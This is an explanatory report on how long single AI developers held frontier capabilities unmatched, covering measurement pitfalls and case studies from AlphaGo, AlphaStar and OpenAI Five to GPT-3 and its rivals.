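# Frontier AI capabilities that one developer held unmatched for a year or more

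## What counts as a year-long lead

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. When one company demonstrates a new capability, the others usually match it within weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale of general capability. By its count, 17 models took first place on that scale between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

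A few capabilities appear to have stayed with one developer for much longer. The candidates range from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to the coding agents of 2026. They include OpenAI's GPT-4, which held first place on the same scale for 352 days. A developer has a lead for as long as no other developer has shown the same capability at the same level. The measured length of a lead can change by a factor of four depending only on which dates are used.

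### Why the length of a lead matters

Much of the thinking about leads comes from a debate about machines that would far exceed human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to dominate the world, which he called having a decisive strategic advantage. In his argument, as Katja Grace summarised it for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap in capability between the first project and the second, and faster progress widens that gap. A six-month lead hardly matters if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, but if it takes a week, a project with a one-month lead finishes before the second has begun.

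Bostrom also worked through an intermediate case, in which the climb takes twelve months and the system does most of the work of improving itself after the ninth. A rival starts six months after the leader. Both projects are climbing at once for half a year, but the leader still wins outright because it finishes in month 12, and the rival doesn't reach its own nine-month point until month 15. To see which gaps are plausible, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century military and space technologies. The nearest follower was one month behind in human spaceflight, about four years behind with the fission bomb, and five years behind with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

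Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought leads would matter much less. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that a self-improving AI might quickly leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use these tools to build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

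Hanson then listed the things that let the best competitor pull away from the others: unequal resources, earlier wins that make the next win easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed information leaks, which shrink the lead because rivals copy the best, and shared standards, which make the leaks easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several of his own, giving the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The two disagreed about whether self-improvement could outpace the leaks.

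Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, pointed to a long trend in which farming and industry gave their first movers a smaller advantage over everyone else than the arrival of animal brains or of humans had. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. One reason he gave is that once people can share information, an insight can spread without its first holders displacing anyone. A reader objected that farms and factories are easy to copy, while code that stays on its owner's server is hard to reverse-engineer. That objection seems half right for present AI models. Outsiders cannot read a closed model's parameters, but they can ask it questions, train their own models on its answers (distillation), hire the engineers who built it, and proceed with more confidence because they know such a model is possible.

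In a reply for Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sided with Hanson. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scorecard of the 2008 debate, put Hanson slightly ahead on the incidental predictions that one can already check.

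Leads too short for world domination can still matter. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a developer whose AI is finished except for six months of work on keeping it under control. A developer with a lead of more than six months can pause to do that work, but one with a shorter lead may be overtaken by a less careful competitor if it pauses. Leads can also matter militarily. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

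### Fast rediscovery and the one-year test

Fast rediscovery is the claim that rivals usually reach a new capability within months, by their own work or from hints. A hint can be a paper, a demonstration, a talkative former employee, or the bare news of success. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a strong version, on which there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the first. (The post's title announces its disagreement.)

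A lead counts as year-long if at least twelve months passed between the leader's original result and the first result by another developer that equaled it on the same measure, such as a benchmark score or a contest result. For each lead, we also check whether rivals were trying to match the capability. The claim is qualified by "usually," so a single counterexample would not refute it. Several year-long leads would weaken it if they concerned capabilities that well-funded rivals wanted and knew to be possible.

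The last step, which people often skip, is to check whether rivals tried to match the result. Suppose a laboratory builds a program that beats professionals at a video game, and no other laboratory works on that game for three years. The three-year lead is no evidence that the feat was hard to repeat. Much better evidence is a rival that scored lower on the same benchmark or launched a competing product that did worse. If no rival result was published, the lead is hard to interpret, since a rival may have matched the result in private or reported its work on a different test.

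### Three dates

Every system has three dates: an internal date, when the developer first gets it working; an announcement date, when the developer shows it publicly; and an availability date, when outsiders can use it.

| | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal date | January 2030 | November 2030 | 10 months |
| Announcement date | April 2030 | February 2031 | 10 months |
| Availability date | July 2030 | May 2031 | 10 months |

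Alder's chief executive claims a 16-month lead, counting from January 2030, when Alder had its system working internally, to May 2031, when Birch's product went on sale. A sceptic gets 4 months by counting from July 2030, when Alder's customers got access, to November 2030, when Birch's system already worked, according to its paper. Both compare one company's internal date with the other's availability date. Comparing the two internal dates gives 10 months, as does comparing the two availability dates, so Alder's lead exceeds a year only in the chief executive's mismatched count.

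Comparing the same kind of date for each developer can still produce more than one figure. If Birch had opened its system to users on the day it first worked, the internal lead would still be 10 months and the lead in availability would be 4 months. Both figures would be correct if each were labeled. Developers seldom publish internal dates, and when they do, they have a reason to make them early. Availability is easier to check because outsiders can run the tests themselves.

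The choice between release dates and publication dates also affects the measured leads of real models. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, has the second-longest stay at the top in Epoch AI's data, at 98 days. That count starts on December 17, 2024, when the version that Epoch tested was released. The same data list publication dates of December 5 for o1 and December 20 for its stronger successor, o3, although users did not get o3 until April 2025. By publication dates, o1 led for 15 days, assuming that the December version of o3 was as good as the one released in April.

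### A model's lead and a developer's lead

A model's lead ends when any other model passes it, even one from the same company, but the developer keeps its lead until another developer catches up. The 98-day count ends on March 25, 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it measures how long a competitor took to pass o1. The 15-day count runs from one OpenAI model to another, so it doesn't measure how long a competitor took. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 passed it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. A full recount by developer lengthens several other short leads in the same way.

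A developer can stay in first place for years without holding any single capability unmatched for a year. If Alder improves its system every three months and Birch equals each version four months after it appears, Alder never loses first place, but none of its capabilities stays exclusive for longer than four months. A rival therefore counts as having matched a capability once it equals the leader's original result, even if the leader has since improved on it.

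Contests can make a lead look longer than it was, because a rival that catches up must wait for the next contest to show it. Say that Alder wins a contest in December 2030, that Birch reaches the same level in its own laboratory in March 2031, and that the contest is held every two years. Birch can't show this in the contest until December 2032, so the record shows a lead of 24 months when the real gap was three. A yearly contest would have shown 12 months, which is still enough to pass the one-year test. The remedy is to give a range for when the rival caught up, from the last contest it lost to the first in which it drew level, and to look for papers published in between. The rival's scores on the old contest's problems also help, though the answers are public by then. This matters for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its best-known contest takes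 place every two years.

### How the ECI and the Arena rank models

A single benchmark is often a poor measure of a long lead. Epoch AI notes in *Interpreting ECI* that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks, linking them through models that have taken several. If one model has taken both an old test and a new one, its scores help show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then place a model that took only the new test on the same scale as one that took only the old test.

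The link between capability and score is an S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI fits for each benchmark. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and s = 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. Models at 170 and 180 should score 95% and 98%. Ten points of capability add 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only three near the top, so distinguishing the strongest models requires harder tests. Epoch AI fits the curves to all models and benchmarks together. The units are arbitrary; Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

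The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with many of the gaps between the top models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.00 against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of 158.16 to 169.22 for Fable 5 and 158.43 to 170.30 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so these figures don't show which model was better. OpenAI's model still kept its lead under the group's rule, which uses the best estimate and sets no threshold for significance. The rule also lets a tiny improvement end a lead, and several of the short leads after GPT-4 would be moderately longer under a stricter rule.

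Scores also change over time, because Epoch AI refits the index with each new batch of results. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scores 138.81 in one Epoch AI table and 140.85 in another, a difference seven times as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. The ranking stays the same if all scores shift together, and Epoch AI reports that refits rarely change it much. Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish, so Epoch AI runs its own tests to limit the effect of selective reporting. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests. A general index can miss a lead in a single speciality, because a specialist model may be the best in the world at its speciality and still score low overall.

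The Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model turns millions of votes into ratings. If d is the gap between two ratings, the higher-rated model should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, excluding ties. That is 64% for a 100-point gap and 51.4% for a 10-point gap. Distinguishing 51.4% from an even split with 95% confidence would take more than 4,600 votes between those two models, if no other comparisons were available.

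More votes shrink that error, but they don't change what voters reward. People can like an answer for its length, layout or friendly tone, and few of them will check a long proof or run a large program. First place in the Arena therefore means that visitors liked that model's answers best on the requests they happened to make. This is good evidence about a chat assistant but weak evidence about a coding agent. The ECI leaves out such ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so agreement between the two rankings is stronger evidence than either alone.

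### What could hold a lead up

Computing power is the most obvious support for a lead. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, costs money and requires chips, and a rival may lack both even if it knows exactly what to do. Bostrom reasoned that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. He also thought a company was more likely to get far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Data can also be scarce, when a company owns or has paid for material that others cannot get.

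Any lead lasts at least as long as a rival needs to train and test its own model. For a large model this takes months, even if the rival has the chips and the recipe on the first day. Bostrom noted that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can enjoy a short monopoly without keeping anything secret. Engineering experience may lengthen the delay. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson holds that most innovation consists of many little things. Papers leave these out, but staff know them and can change employers. The benefits of product feedback are harder to take to a rival. A company with many users sees where its system fails, repairs it, and attracts more users. Hanson had this sort of advantage in mind when he wrote that earlier wins help a competitor win again.

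A lead can also come from rivals' priorities rather than the leader's strengths. A competitor may assign its chips and best people to something else, and the lead lasts until the competitor changes its priorities.

Secrecy comes last because its effect is the hardest to isolate. It can make hiring harder, since many good researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and it helps only where the hidden method is what rivals lack. If rivals still need a year after a developer publishes its method, something other than secrecy sustained the lead. Secrecy was not enough if they catch up in three months even though the developer published nothing. When the leader kept its method secret and also had more chips than anyone else, the length of the lead alone cannot show which advantage mattered. Separating the two requires looking at what rivals did once they had the chips or once the method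 became known.

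## AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, 2016 to 2019

Go is a good first test because DeepMind published AlphaGo's method before the program's most famous win, and several companies then openly tried to catch up. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so a program cannot search every sequence more than a few moves deep. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played only as well as strong amateurs.

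### How AlphaGo worked

Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* that the program combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of the game and chooses the move that does best. The policy network narrowed the search by picking out the few moves worth considering. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

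DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from human experts' games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. The program then played thousands of games against itself, and DeepMind adjusted the policy network toward the moves that led to wins. DeepMind also used games from this self-play to train the value network. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs.

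AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the match secret until January 27, 2016. That week, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described AlphaGo's policy and value networks, its search and its self-play training. Rivals therefore had the method about six weeks before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March.

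They did not have the improvements DeepMind made after the Fan Hui match. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen in May 2017, passed on measurements from David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. The version that beat Lee could give the Fan Hui version a handicap of three stones, which the weaker side places before play starts. A later version, Master, could give the Lee version another three. (Silver warned that handicaps between programs may not convert directly into handicaps between humans.)

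The second big paper, published on October 18, 2017, covered AlphaGo Zero. This program merged the two networks into one and learned entirely from games against itself (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After three days of training it beat the Lee version 100–0, and after 40 days it was stronger than Master.

### The first programs to catch up

In March 2016 the Japanese company Dwango announced that it would challenge AlphaGo by sponsoring Deep Zen Go, a deep-learning version of Zen, one of the strongest existing Go programs. The forum user pookpooi wrote in *Deep Zen Go* that the team thought AlphaGo was about 500 Elo points ahead and aimed to beat it in six to twelve months. Deep Zen Go fell short of that goal. It lost 2–1 to the veteran champion Cho Chikun in November 2016. At the *World Go Championship 2017* in March, it beat Iyama Yuta of Japan but lost to Park Junghwan of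 Korea and Mi Yuting of China. These results match those of a strong professional but are clearly worse than AlphaGo's against Lee.

The Chinese internet company Tencent did better with Fine Art, which 13 researchers built in about a year (TechNode, 2017). *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, a Go forum thread by Uberdude, Novack and others, includes a timeline that draws on Tencent's news site. Tencent began thinking about the project when DeepMind's first paper appeared. Fine Art first beat a professional on August 23, 2016. In November it won five of six games against Park Junghwan but split two with Ke Jie, the world number one. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against world and national champions, including 13 in a row against Ke. In March it won all 11 of its games at the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. Quartz noted that two were against DeepZenGo.

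Fine Art probably matched the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee at some point between November 2016 and March 2017, which makes AlphaGo's lead eight to twelve months. This estimate is rough because AlphaGo and Lee played only five games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to over 99% for AlphaGo's true win rate against him. Fine Art had a much longer record, with 388 wins in 509 games by March 18, but those were online games, which are usually faster than match games and so tend to favour the computer. A stricter test would extend the lead to 14 months, ending in May 2017, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan, the top professional rank. However, Hassabis was describing a level the programs had already reached. On balance, AlphaGo's lead seems to fall slightly short of a year.

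Master's lead came closer to a year. By early January 2017 it had won 60 online games against top players without a loss, as Fortune (2017) reported. That April, Power (2017) wrote in *The Power Report* that Fine Art was not quite as strong, citing its 75% record against professionals. No match could settle the question, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo in May and, as the American Go E-Journal reported, had no plans for a wide release. The next good evidence is from January 2018, when Fine Art started giving professionals two stones. It won 30 of 34 such games and beat Ke Jie in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. If that was roughly Master's level, the lead lasted about a year, or less if Fine Art had passed Master some months earlier.

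Rivals matched the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero sooner. Facebook released ELF OpenGo on May 2, 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's paper. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported a 14–0 record against four of the world's top 30 players, and the final count was 20–0. The humans had unlimited time, while the program had 50 seconds a move. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, considered their later, stronger model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. They could not test it against the larger network that DeepMind trained for 40 days.

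Leela Zero, which ran on computing time contributed by volunteers, was the main open-source competitor to Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Its April 2018 version lost to ELF OpenGo by 198 games to 2. Facebook had first announced a score of 200–0, but replayed the games after finding that Leela Zero had received less time per move. Tian and colleagues still counted Leela Zero as superhuman, so within a year of AlphaGo Zero's announcement the public could download at least two programs that played better than any human.

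### Did rivals wait for the papers or the hardware?

The first paper clearly prompted rivals to start, and Tencent and Dwango both did so within weeks. They could build on earlier work, since several groups had already trained neural networks on human Go games. Facebook's DarkForest had a policy network but no value network when AlphaGo played Lee. Tencent didn't need the second paper to match the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, since Fine Art seems to have done so at least seven months before that paper came out. Secrecy can't explain much of that first lead, because the main method was public before the lead began.

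Hardware was a more serious obstacle, at least for independent programmers. Zen's developer went to Dwango because he could not afford the servers. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, estimated that AlphaGo's hardware cost about a million dollars and did not expect to catch up. He added that the real cost was probably much higher, because the paper described only the methods that had worked.

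Training without human games was even more expensive. DeepMind did not publish the total compute for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI puts Master and Zero above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates from the number of self-play games that the three-day run used about 6,380 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which would have cost about $3 million to rent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares three later programs: AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to Zero; ELF OpenGo; and Wu's own KataGo.

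| Program | Main hardware | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run (outside estimate) | 6,380 TPUs | 3 days | 52 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

TPU-years and GPU-years aren't interchangeable, but the last two rows use the same chip. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, through many modest improvements to the training process. Facebook's team had the published method and thousands of GPUs from the outset, so the replication took only about four months, from early 2018 to a superhuman program by the start of May. Leela Zero's volunteers had the same paper but far less computing power, and they were well behind at that point.

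Secrecy may have mattered more for Master. DeepMind explained the changes only in October 2017, and Fine Art's two-stone wins came three months later. That timing is consistent with Fine Art's team having used the new paper, but also with two years of steady improvement.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind next took on StarCraft II, a real-time video game. Players gather resources, build armies and command hundreds of units while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind revealed its system, AlphaStar, in January 2019. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) describe it in *AlphaStar* as the first AI system to beat a professional at the game. By October, an improved version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players and had reached Grandmaster, the top league.

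AlphaStar began by imitating human games. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), imitation alone brought it to the middling gold league, and it needed reinforcement learning to go further. DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another, including exploiters that trained to find the main agents' weaknesses, so that the main agents would not rely on a strategy that a clever opponent could easily beat. The October version used 12 agents, each training on 32 TPUs for 44 days. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating that run would cost about $3.2 million, excluding tuning and failed attempts.

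Tencent also tried to match AlphaStar. Its *TStarBot-X*, published in November 2020, won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmasters after 57 days of league training. That was 22 months after AlphaStar's debut and 13 months after the stronger version, so AlphaStar went unmatched for more than a year on either count. Even then, the match was only partial, because TStarBot-X played only Zerg, one of the game's three races, in those games, while AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster with all three. A dozen invitation games are also much weaker evidence than a ranking on the public ladder.

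A small academic project pursued the same goal without Tencent's resources. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes agents that could compete with some of the game's built-in bots on a single map. Each agent took several days to train, which severely limited the number of experiments.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins; without them the figure is 99.0%. However, the game was restricted to 17 of the 117 available characters,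 and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which OpenAI Five bought items.

OpenAI Five used existing reinforcement-learning methods at a very large scale. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 on up to 1,536 GPUs and used 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Because OpenAI kept changing its code and the publisher kept updating the game during those ten months, OpenAI developed ways to transfer a trained network to each new version, and did so more than 20 times.

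Afterward OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, with the final code and settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of their games. Much of the original compute had evidently gone into working out what to build. A rival who read the paper could have avoided some of that work, but would still have had to build the training system and connect it to the game. No other developer appears to have published a program that beats professional Dota 2 teams.

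### Does an uncontested lead count?

OpenAI Five is literally a counterexample to fast rediscovery, but it closely resembles the earlier example of a video game that no other laboratory works on, and rivals had little reason to try to match it. Most of the publicity for beating a Dota 2 team goes to whoever does it first. Cai (2019) reported that DeepMind and Facebook had both turned their attention well beyond Go. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^23 FLOP contains no game-playing program after AlphaGo Zero.

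The lack of competition on Dota 2 may itself be evidence of a strong lead, since rivals may have found the task too hard, and failed attempts tend to go unpublished. This is more plausible for university groups, which could not spend millions of dollars on one training run. It is less convincing for the large companies. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to replicate a Go program and then gave the result away, and Tencent worked on both Go and StarCraft. Both companies could have afforded a serious attempt at Dota 2.

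Across the three games, leads also tended to last longer when rivals made less effort to catch up. Several companies tried to match AlphaGo, and the leads of its successive versions lasted between half a year and about a year. One well-funded rival tried to match AlphaStar and published a strong result, but AlphaStar's lead lasted longer. No one visibly tried to match OpenAI Five, which kept its lead indefinitely. Three games can't establish a rule, and StarCraft may be harder to master than Go. Still, AlphaStar is at most weak evidence against fast rediscovery, and OpenAI Five is hardly evidence at all. A lead like AlphaFold 2's is a much better test because many laboratories were already competing in that field.

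## GPT-3 and the models that matched it, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Rivals had far more reason to copy it than a program that plays Dota 2, because OpenAI could sell GPT-3 for writing, translation, answering questions and much else. OpenAI also published a detailed paper on how it built the model. Even so, more than a year passed before another company announced a model that clearly matched GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model well before then but kept it private for a year.

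### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for a task, training it further on thousands of labeled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do without this step. The user writes a few examples into the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then adds a new English sentence, and the model continues the pattern by translating it. The model's parameters don't change. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

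OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had shown only traces of this ability. It answered 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% with just an instruction and 29.9% with examples. On TriviaQA, another quiz, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and beat systems that other groups had fine-tuned for the task. The benefit of examples depended on the model's size. In LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but considerably lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models in the paper.

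GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took nearly five times the compute used for OpenAI Five. In its paper, OpenAI gave the number of layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the mix of training text, 60% of which came from a filtered crawl of the web. It did not release the trained parameters or its training software, but sold access to the model through an online service.

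### Which models matched GPT-3

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | April 2021 | 200 billion | Probably weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | Unclear |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Roughly equal |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Slightly better |
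| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Slightly worse, perhaps much worse |

The first two models, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA, were larger than GPT-3, but size alone doesn't show that they matched it. PanGu-α's developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so by the same rule it used about 15% of GPT-3's compute, and they published no benchmark scores for the full-size version. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperCLOVA almost exactly a year after OpenAI's paper. It may well have matched GPT-3 in Korean, but Naver published detailed results only for versions with up to 82 billion parameters. Two Chinese models from late 2021, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, probably used about as much compute as GPT-3, but they are also hard to compare with it because OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on English.

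The evidence is better for Jurassic-1 Jumbo, from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists how well several models predict different kinds of text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. Jurassic-1 scored 0.669 on web pages against GPT-3's 0.698, and 0.680 on scientific papers against 0.838. GPT-3 was slightly ahead on one collection of books. Jurassic-1 is therefore the first announced model with good evidence of a match, between 14 and 15 months after GPT-3. However, predicting text well is not quite the same as learning from examples. On a high-school reading exam with examples in the prompt, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 47.9% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%. If a match requires a test of that sort, the public lead lasted between 16 and 17 months.

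### Cottier's study and Meta's replication

In 2022 Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how other developers came to have models like GPT-3, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. His summary, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine models, including GPT-3. A model counted as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. That threshold is a third of GPT-3's training compute, so a model could meet it without performing as well as GPT-3. The stricter standard of replication required a developer to train the same architecture from scratch and come within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

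Meta was the first developer to explicitly attempt a replication of GPT-3 and succeed, releasing OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3's paper. The model barely qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Even that assessment now looks generous, and Cottier acknowledged in January 2023 that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. Its release shows when a rival had reproduced GPT-3's method, but probably not when one had matched its performance.

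Meta let researchers apply for its model's parameters, which mattered to people who could not train such a model. But in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's paper, Cottier was 90% confident that no model the public could freely download was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

Copying was much cheaper than inventing. These are Cottier's central estimates:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
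| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost with experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. The 90% range for the cost of GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million, and Cottier warns that many of the study's estimates span a factor of ten.

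### Gopher, a match that DeepMind kept private

DeepMind published its paper on Gopher in December 2021, just over 18 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Gopher was clearly the stronger model. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against 43.9% for GPT-3. On a high-school reading exam, it scored 71.6%, 25 points more than GPT-3. Rae and colleagues found that it beat the best published language-model result on 100 of 124 tasks.

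Gopher's advantage was mostly in knowledge and reading. It scored slightly below GPT-3 on Natural Questions and, when given no examples, on LAMBADA, and it did no better than random guessing in abstract algebra. DeepMind didn't filter MMLU questions out of Gopher's training text, so leaked answers may have raised its MMLU score, but leaks seem unlikely to explain gains on so many different tests.

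According to an appendix to the Gopher paper, DeepMind trained the model for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. Gopher was therefore a year old when DeepMind announced it.

OpenAI had also waited before announcing GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the company could have published its paper four months earlier, and testing the model and writing the paper probably took about another three. Training would then have ended around October 2019, although this is an informed guess. The possible counts are:

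| How to count | GPT-3 | Gopher | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to announcement | May 2020 | December 2021 | 18 months |
| Internal date to internal date | about October 2019 | December 2020 | about 14 months |
| Announcement to internal date | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months |

Rethink Priorities puts the seven-month figure at the top of its summary. It measures the time from GPT-3 becoming public to a strong rival having a better model, but it understates OpenAI's lead because it leaves out the months when OpenAI had GPT-3 and nobody outside knew. Measuring from one announcement to the other overstates the lead by about four months, because DeepMind kept its model secret for a year, longer than OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret.

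The silence about Gopher misled people at the time. In September 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2022 would be 57.1%. When they made these predictions, Gopher had existed for nine months and could already beat that score.

DeepMind never opened Gopher to the public, so it has no availability date. The nearest comparison is AI21's online service, which opened with Jurassic-1 in August 2021, 14 months after OpenAI's service admitted its first outside users in June 2020. GPT-3 therefore narrowly passes the one-year test on all three kinds of date, though the gap between internal dates depends on a guess about when OpenAI finished the model.

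### Money, engineers or doubt

OpenAI had published GPT-3's method, so rivals did not have to rediscover it. Cottier concludes that neither data nor algorithms held them back much. Producing the raw text for GPT-3's training set would have cost about $660,000, far less than the compute. The largest obstacle for most groups was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size.

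EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but had problems with both hardware and expertise. A cloud company lent it chips for free, but too few, and in early 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters that was clearly worse than GPT-3. The group's lead engineer thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skill to succeed with enough hardware, which seems optimistic because the team never got to try.

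The skill required is mostly engineering. A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across hundreds or thousands of chips, keep those chips in use, and work out what went wrong when training fails. A larger budget can partly make up for a lack of this skill. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 on a total computing budget of $2 million would have required staff and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million to spend on less efficient training and more failed attempts, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it.

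Neither shortage explains the delay at the richest companies. DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 of Google's chips, and Google had at least as much hardware. Cottier thinks these companies were not convinced that scale was worth paying for. OpenAI had reported in January 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows, so a developer can estimate a larger run's results in advance. GPT-3's results followed the curve, with little deviation, as compute grew by another factor of 100.

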